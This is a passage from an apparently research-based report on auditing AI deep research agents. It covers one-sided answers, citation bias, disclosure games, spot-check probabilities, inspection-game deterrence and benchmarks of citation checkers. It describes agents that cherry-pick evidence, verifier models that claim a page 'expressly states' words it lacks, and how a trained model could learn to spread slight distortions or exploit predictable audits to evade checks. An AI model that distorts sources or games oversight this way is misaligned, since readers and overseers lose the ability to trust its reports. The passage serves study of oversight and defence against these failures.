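Other comparisons were less favourable to CESS. Moving any estimate towards a fixed value makes it less dependent on document order, so Xiao and colleagues also compared CESS with simpler smoothing at equal error. CESS depended less on order in 10 of 28 settings, and the other 18 showed no clear difference. When they matched the methods on order dependence instead, CESS had lower error in 3 settings and higher error in 10. In searches of up to ten rounds on the debate claims, a simple method that moved the Opened Mean towards the average result from earlier questions had an error of 0.243, compared with 0.310 for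 CESS. CESS also put the evidence in the wrong category 52.1% of the time, compared with 41.9% for the Opened Mean.

The experiment with the public agent gives stronger evidence for the underlying problem than for this remedy. Each pair of searches began with the same query and documents, and only the ranking differed. By the fourth round, 63.9% of the pairs had produced different queries and 75.0% had selected a different sequence of documents. The change in ranking was enough to alter what the agent searched for and selected, with no motive on its part.

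### What the correction leaves open

An overseer may also want to know how much a ranking or a stopping rule distorted the search, but CESS cannot measure this. If CESS works perfectly, it gives −0.4 for the school studies whether the favourable ones came first or last, even though the agent read very different evidence in the two cases. Measuring a rule's effect requires changing the rule and running the search again.

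Xiao and colleagues ran 4,800 further searches in which either the agent or a random draw chose the documents, and either the agent or a fixed limit ended the search. The effect of letting the agent choose the documents was moderately repeatable across runs. Differences between CESS estimates correlated only weakly with this effect, with rank correlations of 0.24 and 0.27 for the two models. The effect of letting the agent decide when to stop was hardly repeatable, so one unusually early stop would be poor evidence that an agent consistently stops early.

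The method also depends on a fixed pool and accurate logs. On the open web, nobody has a complete list of relevant documents or knows how likely an agent was to open each one. Whoever assembles the pool can slant it, and a CESS estimate would then have the same slant. The pool average also doesn't establish what is true. By default it gives a small, weak study the same weight as a large, careful one, although evaluators can set other weights in advance.

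CESS also examines what an agent reads, but the agent can still be selective when it writes. If it opens all 20 school studies and cites only the 6 favourable ones, the Opened Mean is correct at −0.4, but the report still misleads. An overseer would need a second comparison, between the documents opened and the documents cited. A large gap would be more suspicious than a narrow search, because the agent had opened the evidence it left out. Neither comparison measures intent, though, since the agent may have dropped the other 14 studies because it judged them weak or because they were lost in an intermediate summary.

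### One-sided answers to debate questions

Tests of commercial agents show that one-sided answers are common. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked several systems 168 debate questions from ProCon, a nonpartisan website. A language model classified each statement in the answers as agreeing with the question's slant, disagreeing with it or neutral. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement that agreed and one that disagreed.

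In August 2025, the rates of one-sided answers from five deep research agents ranged from 54.7% for GPT-5 Deep Research to 94.8% for Copilot Think Deeper. These products have since changed, so the figures describe that generation of agents. *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024) had already reported that three earlier answer engines gave one-sided answers to roughly 50% to 80% of debate questions.

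GPT-5 Deep Research had the best citations of the five agents. It cited every source it listed, and those sources supported 87.5% of its relevant statements, but more than half of its answers to debate questions were one-sided. Readers can therefore learn little about a report's balance by checking its citations.

The test could understate the problem, because it would count six statements for a proposal and one against as balanced. It could also overstate the problem, because many of the questions ask for one side. An agent asked "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" has arguably answered the question if it lists only reasons why alternative energy cannot.

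Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also asked GPT-5 Deep Research opposite versions of one question. Asking why we should ban bottled water produced mostly reasons for a ban. Asking why we should not produced arguments that bottled water has a smaller environmental footprint than other packaged drinks and that bans push people towards sugary ones. The agent could evidently find material for both sides, and the wording of the question determined which side the reader saw. A school authority that asks "Why does this programme work?" may therefore get a more favourable selection of evidence than one that asks whether it works.

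### A lean towards supportive citations

A selection of sources can also be one-sided when the user has no visible preference. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language processing and had six language models fill the gaps. Each model saw the surrounding sentences, the section heading and some details of the paper, and had to write a new sentence and suggest as many real papers as the human authors had cited. Another model then judged whether each sentence cited the earlier work in support, in contrast or in passing.

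Among the human sentences, 21% were supporting and 19% were contrasting. All six models wrote fewer contrasting sentences, between 10.7% and 17.2%, and five of the six wrote more supporting ones, up to 41%. Where the human sentence was contrasting, the models wrote a supporting one in 12.5% to 31.1% of cases. The opposite change occurred in 3.6% to 7.6% of cases. A second judge model found even fewer contrasting sentences, so the shortage does not seem to result from the choice of judge.

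For the same type of citation, the models also chose papers that had been cited 1.3 to 4.5 times as often as those the human authors chose. Humans tended to draw their contrasting citations from newer and less-cited papers. A system that favors well-known work is therefore likely to miss some of the criticism, even if it is not biased against criticism itself.

This is indirect evidence about cherry-picking. The models suggested papers from memory rather than searching for them, and many of their suggestions could not be matched to a database. "Contrasting" also covers rival methods and baselines, which are not always counterevidence. Still, the experiment shows that a lean towards support can appear in a task with no overseer and no reward for a favourable conclusion. Earlier training may have taught the models to write agreeably, but the results do not connect that habit to source checks.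 An overseer who finds a one-sided report should consider this lean as a possible explanation before suspecting a strategy.

### Why a sceptical reader cannot always force disclosure

The economist Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considered a salesman who cannot lie about his product but can choose which facts to mention, much like the writer of a report whose citations are all accurate. Milgrom argued that a sufficiently sceptical buyer can force the salesman to reveal everything.

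Suppose the school authority knows that an agent has found the result of a further trial, a number from 0 to 100 with every value equally likely. The agent wants the programme to look as good as possible, and it can either reveal the true number or say nothing. If the authority took silence to mean an average result of 50, an agent with anything above 50 would reveal it. The authority would then take silence to mean a result below 50, or 25 on average, so an agent with anything above 25 would reveal it too. The same reasoning repeats until the authority takes silence to mean a result of 0, and the agent gains nothing by hiding the number.

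The same argument applies to the 20 studies. If the authority knows that the agent read all 20 and sees only 6 in the report, it can treat the other 14 as unfavourable, so leaving them out would not mislead it.

This reasoning fails when the reader does not know what evidence the writer holds, a case Ronald Dye analysed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose the authority thinks there is only a 50% chance that the agent found the further trial. If the agent does not mention the trial, the authority cannot tell whether the agent left out a bad result or never found the trial.

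With these numbers, the agent reveals any result above about 41 and hides the rest. The cut-off is the point at which revealing the result and staying silent leave the authority with the same belief. If the cut-off is *t*, silence can come from an agent that found nothing, in which case the expected result is 50, or from one that found a result below *t*, which averages *t*/2. Weighting these two cases by how often they occur gives

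*t* = (50 + (*t*/100) × (*t*/2))/(1 + *t*/100)

and the solution is *t* ≈ 41.

The authority's estimate of 41 for silence is correct on average but can be badly wrong in a particular case. If an agent stays silent about a trial result of 5, the authority values it at 41. An agent that searched honestly and found nothing also falls under suspicion. If the authority were 90% sure that the agent had found the trial, the cut-off would fall to about 24. At complete certainty it would fall to zero, which is Milgrom's result. An agent can therefore hide less when the overseer knows more about what it found.

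A deep research agent could disclose evidence as selectively as a salesman does without planning to. Training could reinforce this pattern if it rewarded favourable conclusions and accurate citations but did not penalise omissions. The reader in Milgrom's model also has to know which way the writer is biased. That is fairly clear when a seller describes a product, but an agent's bias may come from the wording of a question or a preference for popular papers.

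An overseer can use logs to find some of the evidence that a report omits. If she has an accurate log of the 20 studies that the agent opened, she can ask why it cited only 6. The log helps less if the agent avoided unfavourable evidence by never opening the other 14, because those studies won't appear in it. To find them, she needs information from outside the agent's search, perhaps from a second search or from an opponent with a reason to produce them.

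## How often does a random spot check find a distortion?

A spot check can find a distorted citation only if the draw includes it, and it cannot find studies that the report leaves out. In the school report, a random check of 20 of the 200 pairs has a 10% chance of including any given pair. If four pairs are distorted, the check has about a 35% chance of including at least one, and even then the overseer may not notice the distortion.

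### The chance of drawing a distorted pair

Suppose a report contains *N* pairs, of which *k* are distorted, and the overseer checks *n*. Write C(*N*, *n*) for the number of ways to choose *n* pairs from *N*. In a uniform random draw, all these samples are equally likely. A sample that misses every distortion consists entirely of sound pairs, and there are C(*N* − *k*, *n*) such samples. The chance of drawing at least one distorted pair is therefore

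1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*)/C(*N*, *n*)

For four distortions, it is easiest to take the distorted pairs one at a time. The first has a 180/200 chance of falling outside the sample of 20. If it does, the second has a 179/199 chance, and so on. The chance that all four fall outside is

(180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) × (177/197) ≈ 0.654

which leaves a 34.6% chance of drawing at least one.

The overseer also has to recognise the distortion. If her sensitivity is *s* and each miss is independent of the others, she overlooks all *x* distorted pairs in a sample with probability (1 − *s*)^*x*. Averaging over the possible values of *x*, the chance that she finds at least one is

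1 − Σ (1 − *s*)^*x* × C(*k*, *x*) × C(*N* − *k*, *n* − *x*)/C(*N*, *n*)

At a sensitivity of 0.5, an illustrative value, her chance with four distortions falls from 34.6% to 18.6%.

| Distorted pairs among 200 | Chance that 20 checks find one, *s* = 1 | Chance that 20 checks find one, *s* = 0.5 | Checks needed for a 95% chance, *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 190 |
| 4 | 34.6% | 18.6% | 105 |
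| 10 | 66.0% | 40.5% | 51 |
| 34 | 98.0% | 83.8% | 16 |

The last row shows how many faulty pairs a human author would produce at the error rate Baethge and Jergas found in medicine. A sample of 20 is very likely to catch careless errors at that rate, but it is unreliable for finding a handful of distortions. To be 95% sure of catching at least one of four distortions, the overseer would have to check more than half the report.

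With a sensitivity of 0.5, she cannot reach a 95% chance of finding at least one of four distortions. Even if she checks all 200 pairs, she misses all four with probability 0.5⁴, or about 6%. This assumes the misses are independent. If she can recognise only half of all *kinds* of distortion, and all four are of one kind, a full check finds them only half the time, and rereading the same pairs would not help.

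*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same sampling formula to a different audit. A client pays a cloud company to fine-tune a model (train it further on the client's data) and wants to confirm that the company did the agreed work. The client has a random sample of the computation's blocks rerun in secure hardware. If the company tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks, checking ten exposes it about 65% of the time. Jin and colleagues conclude that a rational cheat would tamper with as few blocks as possible. The same reasoning applies to a writer who needs only one false claim to support a conclusion.

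### What a clean sample leaves possible

Suppose the overseer checks 20 pairs and finds nothing wrong. If the report contained 26 distorted pairs, a perfect checker would still get a clean sample 5.3% of the time. With 27, the chance is 4.7%. By the usual 95% standard, she can rule out 27 or more distorted pairs, but the report may still contain up to 26, or 13% of its pairs.

For a much longer report, the upper bound on the share of distorted pairs after a clean sample of 20 approaches 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. If she recognises only half the distortions she draws, the bound rises to almost 28%.

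An overseer who audits the same system repeatedly is more likely to find a distortion. Suppose every report of 200 pairs contains one distortion, and she checks 20 pairs in each with a sensitivity of 0.5. Her chance of finding the distortion in any one report is 5%, but after 59 reports she has a 95% chance of having found at least one. People may already have acted on the earlier reports by then.

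### Average accuracy and decisive claims

A report with four distorted pairs out of 200 has an error rate of 2%, far below the rate for medical authors. But if its conclusion depends on the claims in those four pairs, the conclusion has no support.

A uniform sample of 20 pairs contains 0.4 decisive claims on average, so it mostly tests the other 196. It contains none of the four decisive claims 65% of the time, and all four about once in 13,350 draws. The overseer may therefore get an accurate estimate of the average error rate from pairs about staffing and enrolment, but learn nothing about whether the programme raised reading scores.

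The average would be more informative if errors were spread evenly across the report. Ordinary mistakes might be spread almost evenly, although there are probably more of them in hard claims. It is least safe to assume an even spread when the writer gains more from distorting some claims than others.

### When the writer responds to the audit

The calculations so far treat the number of distortions as fixed, but in an inspection game that number depends on the checks. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys mathematical models of these games, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party follows rules it could gain by breaking.

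Suppose an undetected distortion gains the writer *w* compared with a faithful citation, and a detected one costs *L*. The overseer checks the pair with probability *p* and recognises the distortion with probability *s*, so she detects it with probability *ps*. The writer's expected gain is

(1 − *ps*) × *w* − *ps* × *L*

Distortion stops paying when this is zero or less, which requires

*ps* ≥ *w*/(*w* + *L*)

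Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives an equivalent condition for a state deciding whether to violate an arms control treaty.

If *w* = 1 and *L* = 4, the overseer needs *ps* to be at least 0.2 to deter distortion. She would have to check 40 of the 200 pairs if her sensitivity were perfect, and 80 if it were 0.5. If her sensitivity is below 0.2, even checking every pair does not deter distortion. With her budget of 20 pairs and a sensitivity of 0.5, *ps* is 0.05, and the loss from detection would have to be at least 19 times the gain.

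Avenhaus applies the same reasoning to ticket inspections on public transport. A passenger who pays loses the fare, and one who doesn't pay loses the fine if inspected. The two options cost the same on average when the probability of inspection equals the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, for example, inspectors would have to check one passenger in 20.

The gain from cheating also depends on how hard it is to be honest. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) describes a loan applicant who can either earn a credential, which lowers their payoff by 0.6, or misstate their assets, which lowers it by 0.2. If the lender catches the lie, the applicant ends up 2 units worse off than if it had accepted them. When the lender checks 5% of asset statements, lying lowers the payoff by 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so the applicant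 lies. When it checks 40%, lying lowers the payoff by 1.0 on average, so the applicant earns the credential. For a report writer, the honest alternative is to find a source that supports the claim. The easier that is, the less checking it takes to make distortion unattractive.

False alarms make deterrence harder, because a faithful writer then risks the penalty too. Suppose the overseer wrongly flags a faithful pair that she checks with probability *a*, and the writer loses *L* each time. Distortion now stops paying when

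*p* × [*s*(*w* + *L*) − *aL*] ≥ *w*

With *w* = 1, *L* = 4 and *s* = 0.5, a false-alarm rate of 10% raises the number of pairs she must check from 80 to 96. If the rate exceeds 37.5%, she cannot deter distortion however many pairs she checks. Checking more than deterrence requires can also do harm. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find, in a simple version of their model, that accuracy peaks at the level of auditing that just deters cheating, because further audits have no cheating left to prevent and only risk flagging honest applicants.

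### Spreading a limited budget

Claims can differ in the writer's gain *wᵢ* from an undetected distortion, the loss *Lᵢ* if it is caught, the probability *pᵢ* of a check, and the check's sensitivity *sᵢ*. The expected gain from distorting claim *i* is *wᵢ* − *pᵢsᵢ*(*wᵢ* + *Lᵢ*).

One way to spend a limited budget is to make the largest of these gains as small as possible. The overseer starts with the most tempting claim and raises its check rate until its expected gain falls to that of the next most tempting. She then raises both together, and continues in this way until the budget runs out. If *u* is the gain that remains, each claim with *wᵢ* above *u* gets the rate

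*pᵢ* = (*wᵢ* − *u*)/(*sᵢ*(*wᵢ* + *Lᵢ*))

and the rest get no checks. When all claims have the same gain, loss and sensitivity, the rule reduces to uniform sampling.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, derive this rule for people who may misreport their circumstances, such as applicants for a US benefit limited to those with less than $2,000 in countable assets. They assume that an audit always detects a false statement and leave unreliable verification to future work, so the sensitivity term is an addition to their formula.

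Suppose the writer of the school report gains 4 from an undetected distortion of a decisive claim, gains 1 from an undetected distortion of any other claim, and loses 4 whenever a distortion is detected. To remove the incentive to distort, a perfect checker must check each decisive claim with probability 4/8 = 0.5 and each other claim with probability 1/5 = 0.2. That takes an average of 2 checks for the decisive claims and 39.2 for the rest, about twice her budget of 20.

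If she follows the rule anyway, she checks each decisive claim 43% of the time and each other claim 9% of the time. Distorting any claim then still yields a gain of about 0.53, so her checks make distortion less profitable but don't deter it for any claim. Deterrence can have a sharp threshold. In one example by Das and colleagues, every applicant with a reason to lie does so if the audit rate is just below 25%, and none does if it is just above.

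An overseer who cares mainly about the conclusion can do better by concentrating her checks on the claims where distortion would do the most harm. For example, she can draw at random two of the four decisive claims and 18 of the other 196. Each decisive claim then has a 50% chance of being checked, which is enough to cancel the writer's expected gain from distorting it. If all four are distorted, her sample will always include two of them, whereas a uniform draw would include at least one only 34.6% of the time. The minor claims get almost the same coverage as before. If a check detects a distortion only half the time (a sensitivity of 0.5), she has to check all four decisive claims every time to get the same deterrence, which leaves 16 checks for the rest.

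Ebrahimi and Franceschetti reach a similar principle by asking where another unit of auditing deters the most harm for the resources it uses. They also note that a writer may have several routes to the same conclusion, such as exaggerating either the first trial or the second. Checking for one exaggeration does little good if the writer can safely use the other, so the overseer has to deter both. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that finding the best allocation is NP-hard when there are many overlapping routes and a fixed cap on inspections, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. An exact solution is feasible when there are only a few routes.

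### Why the draw must be unpredictable

The deterrence condition applies to each pair separately. If the overseer always checks the first 20 pairs, her average rate is 10%, but the probability of a check is 1 for those pairs and 0 for the other 180. A writer who knows this can distort any of the 180 without risk.

In 1997, Munich's city treasurer complained that ticket inspectors recovered only about half of what they cost, although under Avenhaus's model, fines should cover the cost. Avenhaus notes that the fare, the fine and the inspection rate roughly fitted the model. He suggests that the shortfall arose partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could start checking, so the inspections were not purely random.

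An overseer should also wait until a report is final before drawing the sample to check. In the scheme by Jin and colleagues, the cloud company commits to a record of its work before the client chooses which blocks to check. If the client starts checking while the work is still in progress, the company may notice a pattern and shift its tampering to blocks that seem less likely to be checked. An overseer who checks a report section by section while an agent is still writing it could reveal the same kind of pattern to the agent.

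The overseer can publish how often she checks each kind of claim, as long as nobody can predict which claims she will draw. Avenhaus shows that announcing an inspection policy can help the inspector. In his model with false alarms, an inspector who just chooses whether to verify cannot secure full compliance, but one who credibly commits in advance to a strict enough test can, even though a stricter test raises more false alarms. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti add that agents respond to the audit rate they expect, so hiding the rate weakens deterrence if agents underestimate it.

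### One check and no penalty

Spot checks deter a writer only if the writer has something to lose. In *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) study a listener who can check only one fact and can punish a false statement only by rejecting the speaker's request. The speaker wants the request accepted whatever the facts are, so a speaker with a weak case will claim to have a strong one.

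Suppose the school authority should adopt the programme only if reading scores rose and the gain lasted. Both claims are in the report, but the overseer can check only one. There are three cases to compare: both claims are true, only the first is true, or only the second is true.

If she picks a claim at random and accepts the report when it passes, she never rejects the fully true report and wrongly accepts each half-true one 50% of the time. If she always checks the first claim, she always catches one of the half-true reports and never catches the other. If she rejects everything, her only mistake is rejecting the true report. Under each rule, the probabilities of a mistake in the three cases add up to 1. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule can bring the total below 1, a result they call the L-principle. Checking one claim at random therefore doesn't lower the total, but it does prevent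 a writer from exploiting advance knowledge of which claim will go unchecked.

The best rule depends on how the facts combine. In one example, there are three facts and the listener should accept if at least two are favourable. The best rule is then to ask the speaker to name two favourable facts and check one of them at random. If all combinations are equally likely, the listener makes a mistake in 3/16 of cases, compared with 1/4 under the best rule that doesn't use chance.

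In another example, the listener should accept if two numbers between 0 and 1 add up to at least 1. If the listener checks one number at random, the decision is wrong 25% of the time. If the speaker chooses which number to check, and the listener accepts when it is at least 2/3, the decision is wrong 17% of the time. The listener gains by letting the speaker choose because a single high number is good evidence that the sum is at least 1.

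That concession is safe only because the listener knows how the facts combine and sets the standard in advance. *Selected Facts* reverses the roles. The sender sets the rule for choosing which facts to show, and the receiver cannot obtain any independently. This receiver is much closer to someone who reads a report without checking it.

### What carries over to a trained model

Detection during training lowers a language model's reward, so the model doesn't have to weigh gain against penalty the way a fare dodger weighs the fare against the fine. If a distorted pair earns *w* more reward than a faithful one when it passes and *L* less when it fails, the same inequality determines which earns more on average, and training tends to favour that one. Announcing the check rate therefore makes no difference unless the model can use the information.

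The rate during training is the one that matters. After training, a spot check on a finished report can deter a model only if the model anticipates it. The result can still affect later models if developers use it to train them or to choose between versions.

A distortion may raise a model's total reward even when it is detected. Das and colleagues assume that the penalty is at least as large as the payment, so nobody would lie if an audit were certain. Training rewards do not guarantee this. The citation reward in *DEEPRUBRIC* is an average over all claims, so in a report with 200 claims, one failed claim lowers it by at most 1/200, or 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose developers add this to a separate reward for overall quality, and a distorted claim makes the report persuasive enough to raise that reward by 0.01. The distortion then increases the total reward even if the verifier catches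 it every time. Checking more claims or using a more sensitive verifier would not fix this. Developers would have to increase the penalty or withdraw the quality reward when a decisive claim fails.

Deterrence also doesn't guarantee better sourcing. In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, an applicant for whom improving isn't worthwhile gives up when cheating is no longer worthwhile either. A report writer could similarly drop a claim or admit that it found no support. This is good for the reader, but training will encourage it only if the reward doesn't penalise such an admission more than a distortion.

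The least realistic assumptions in the inspection models are about detection. Jin and colleagues assume that a check exposes any tampered block, so the cheater in their model concentrates the damage in a few blocks. In the main model by Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, the chance of detection depends on which features an applicant fakes, not on how much the applicant fakes them. But a source checker is more likely to notice an invented result than a missing "may". When Ebrahimi and Franceschetti let detection depend on the size of the fake, an applicant can do better by spreading it over several features than by concentrating it in one. By analogy, training against a checker that catches only gross distortions could favour many slight ones.

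Developers can measure *w* and *L* directly by scoring a faithful report and a distorted version of it with the same reward. A transport company or a tax office can only guess what a cheat stands to gain.

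## Which distortions do checkers tend to miss?

A distortion can escape a spot check because nobody compares the claim with its source, or because the checker compares them and doesn't see the problem. Choosing which claims to check at random helps with the first failure but not the second. In tests of the second, checkers catch most citations to unrelated sources. They do much worse when the source is on topic but doesn't support the specific claim, or when relevant evidence is missing.

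### How often readers open cited sources

People rarely open the sources that AI systems cite, so an overseer can't count on other readers to catch what her sample leaves out. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a generated summary that links to sources. Users clicked one of those links in about 1% of their visits to pages with an overview. They ended their browsing session after 26% of these visits, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

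The study counted clicks on only the first three sources in each overview. The researchers also collected the result pages in April, so some overviews may have differed from the ones people saw. If people commonly clicked on sources, neither problem would be likely to lower the measured rate to 1%.

Chatbot users also seldom follow links. According to *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), 5.4% of US ChatGPT sessions between October 2024 and July 2025 led to a visit to an outside site. In July 2025, users made such a visit after 1.3% of messages. Many of these conversations presumably contained no citations, so the rate for answers with sources would be higher.

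These figures come from quick searches and chats. A school authority that has ordered a long report has more reason to open the sources, but neither study measures how often such readers do. Still, the overseer shouldn't assume that someone else will check the 180 pairs she doesn't.

### Pairs that drop out of the sample

A random draw gives every pair the same chance of a check only if the overseer completes each check she draws. Suppose 30 of the 200 pairs cite articles behind a paywall, and whenever she draws one of these, she replaces it with a pair that is easier to open. She still checks 10% of the pairs overall but none of those 30, so a writer could distort all of them without risk.

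Onweller and colleagues' automated checker counts a link as failed if a paywall or a block on automated visitors keeps it from reading the page. This makes sense in a test of whether readers can reach a source, but it gives a sound citation to a subscription journal the same mark as a dead link. If developers used that mark as a reward, they would discourage models from citing such journals, even when the models represent them accurately.

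Long sources create a different gap, because a checker may open the document and never reach the relevant passage. The judge that Onweller and colleagues used to decide whether a page was on topic saw only its first 5,000 characters, or about two printed pages. It could recognise the subject of a 400-page evaluation from its introduction, but it couldn't see a result on page 60. (They mention no such limit for the judge that assessed specific facts.)

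A page number would narrow the search, but writers often don't give one. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested whether language models can check legal citations. Only 36% of the case citations in the paper's set of court opinions, and 23% in its set of legal briefs, included a page number. Without one, a checker might have to search an entire judgment.

There is less evidence about sources in languages other than English. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that chatbots gave fewer citations and less accurate answers in Hindi, and it suggests that poor retrieval of relevant pages caused both. But it tested chatbots that write answers, not checkers. The main tests of checkers in this section use English text, so their results don't show how many distortions a checker would miss in a Hindi or Chinese source.

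Claims without a citation are never in the sample, but some tools label them. Asta, a research assistant from the institute Ai2, marks a claim "LLM memory" when it has retrieved no relevant passage for it. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) found such claims mainly in the first of two rounds of data collection and hardly any in the second. These labels let an overseer sample uncited claims separately instead of reading the report to find them.

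### The right topic without the support

A checker who has the source may be tempted to accept it because it discusses the right subject, even if it doesn't support the claim. Onweller and colleagues gave models 130 research questions. For each of the 11 commercial models, more than 80% of the cited pages were on topic, but the pages supported the specific facts they were cited for in only 39% to 77% of cases.

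GPT-5.4's results give a rough idea of how many unsupported claims a topic check would miss. The cited page failed to support the claim in 52.3% of cases, but it was off topic in only 6.3%. Even if every off-topic page had been cited for an unsupported claim, a topic check would have caught at most 12% of the unsupported claims. A link check would have caught almost none, since only one of the model's 2,159 links failed.

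Verma measured the same weakness more directly by altering real citations. In the easiest version, he replaced the cited case with an unrelated one. In a harder version, he substituted another case cited nearby in the same document. In the hardest, he kept the case and changed only the page number. Fourteen model configurations then judged whether the cited text supported the legal claim. When a citation named a page, they saw only that page, so they didn't have to search for the passage.

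| Change to the citation | Caught in court opinions | Caught in legal briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated case | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Another case cited nearby | 74–93% | Not tested |
| Wrong page of the same case | 37–61% | 52–83% |

The wrong page usually concerns the same dispute and often the same statute, so it looks relevant. More capable models weren't reliably better at spotting wrong pages. Claude Opus 4.6 caught the fewest in court opinions and the second fewest in briefs. It also raised the fewest false alarms, rejecting 4% of the valid citations in court opinions, compared with 35% for GPT-4o, which caught the most wrong pages there. Catch rates therefore differ partly because some models reject citations of any kind more readily.

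Some of the altered citations may still have been valid, because a neighbouring page can support the same point. Three legal analysts labelled a small sample, and their verdicts matched the intended labels 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs. The true detection rates may therefore be somewhat higher than those in the table, but the analysts disagreed with the intended labels too rarely to explain why detection was lower for wrong pages than for unrelated cases.

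### Confirmation of text that isn't there

A verifier's explanation can make a missed error harder to spot. Verma examined the cases where GPT-5 had accepted a wrong page number, and in roughly two-thirds of them GPT-5 wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something it did not contain. In one case, a court had cited page 364 of an opinion for the principle that statements must be analysed in context. Verma changed the citation to page 371, which is about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted it and quoted a sentence about context that was nowhere on the page.

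GPT-5 may have recalled the words from elsewhere in a well-known opinion or invented them. Either way, an overseer who reads only the explanation would think the model had found the passage.

A simple text search would have caught many of these misses. Most of the citations with a wrong page came with a verbatim quotation, and in 92% of the ones GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were absent from the cited page. A search doesn't help with a paraphrase, or with an exact quotation whose meaning depends on the next paragraph, but it does replace one check that a language model can get wrong.

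Verma also tried a stricter prompt, telling the models to look for quoted words, to judge the specific page rather than the case, and to claim that a page "expressly states" something only if the words or a close paraphrase appeared there. In court opinions, this raised the detection rate for wrong pages by 10 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. It also made every model reject more valid citations.

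Whether the stricter prompt is worth the extra false alarms depends on the model. With it, GPT-5 caught 69% of the wrong pages instead of 56%, while its false alarms rose from 12% to 17%. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 78% instead of 59%, but its false alarms tripled from 12% to 36%. Assuming the same gain of 1 and loss of 4 as earlier, the stricter prompt would reduce the number of pairs an overseer must check to deter this distortion from about 87 to 72 with GPT-5. With Gemini, the number would stay at about 82.

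### Planted failures in research reports

Deep research reports can go wrong in more ways than a legal citation can. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built a test of whether language models used as judges notice such failures. They started with the reports and working records of strong research agents. For each type of failure, they chose one place in the text and had a language model rewrite only that place to contain the failure. The edit had to read naturally.

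Two annotators then confirmed that the new version contained the failure, that the original did not have it at that place, and that no other serious damage came with it. The final benchmark has 472 pairs: 140 with a failure in the agent's reasoning, 132 in its use of tools, and 200 in the report. A judge scores each version separately and succeeds if the original gets the higher score.

When judges scored a whole record or report at once, the best overall result was 45.7% for reasoning, 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for reports. A tie counts as a miss, so a judge that gives both versions the same score gets 0%, while one that guesses without ties gets about 50%. The judges' scores often failed to reflect a known defect, but these results don't measure how likely a checker is to find a distortion by comparing one claim with its source.

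The results also varied a lot by type of failure. The table shows three of the stronger judges.

| Planted failure | Pairs | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent chose the wrong tool | 11 | 63.6% | 90.9% | 81.8% |
| Agent's claim not backed by retrieved sources | 54 | 46.3% | 37.0% | 51.9% |
| Agent omitted or invented evidence in its reasoning | 71 | 19.7% | 33.8% | 21.1% |
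| Report had a bad citation, unsupported conclusion or fabrication | 83 | 51.8% | 33.7% | 37.3% |
| Report was incomplete or off topic | 58 | 39.7% | 39.7% | 29.3% |

Two of the three judges usually noticed when the agent chose the wrong tool, which is visible in the record itself, though there were only 11 such pairs. A judge has to remember what the agent found to notice that it left evidence out. No judge in the study scored above 38% on the category that combines omitted and invented evidence.

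"Evidence omission" has two meanings in this benchmark. In an agent's reasoning, it means the agent collected relevant evidence but left it out of its answer. This is close to cherry-picking, as when an agent opens all 20 studies of the reading programme and uses only the 6 favourable ones. In a finished report, it means the report states a conclusion without enough evidence. An overseer could suspect the second kind from the report alone, but she needs the agent's records to find the first.

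Judges did better when they scored one step or passage at a time. On report failures, GPT-5.4 rose from 38.0% to 55.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 32.5% to 56.9%. This approach particularly helped judges notice conclusions without enough evidence, but they were better at detecting that an answer had drifted from its question when they scored whole reports. Wang and colleagues also found that judges did worse when they had to pick the original from among four to seven flawed versions. That task is closer to how developers use a judge to choose among drafts.

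### Conclusions stronger than their sources

Checkers who examine smaller units can miss distortions that appear only when they consider several sources together. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied "smoothing", their term for drawing conclusions that are more decisive than the cited evidence allows. For example, a report might correctly describe one trial in which the reading programme worked and another in which it helped only struggling readers, then conclude that the programme works for all pupils.

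Singha Roy and colleagues' method extracts a report's main conclusions and has two agents search every document the report cites. One looks for evidence that supports each conclusion, and the other for evidence that limits or contradicts it. The method groups the findings by topic, and a judge model rates each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The researchers treat a score of 3 or more as materially misleading.

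For every combination of the seven systems and four question sets, at least 22% of conclusions reached that level. On the largest set, the share was 27% for OpenAI's Sol 5.6, 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. Language models extracted the conclusions, gathered the evidence and assigned the scores, so these rates depend on how strictly those models read, and the gaps between systems are more convincing than the exact rates.

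A source check that compares one sentence with one citation at a time can pass the sentences about both trials in the school example and miss the problem with the conclusion drawn from them. The second agent in this method avoids this because it looks for contrary evidence. But it searches only the documents the report cites, so it wouldn't find the 14 unfavourable studies that a cherry-picked report leaves out.

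### People who check a usually correct model

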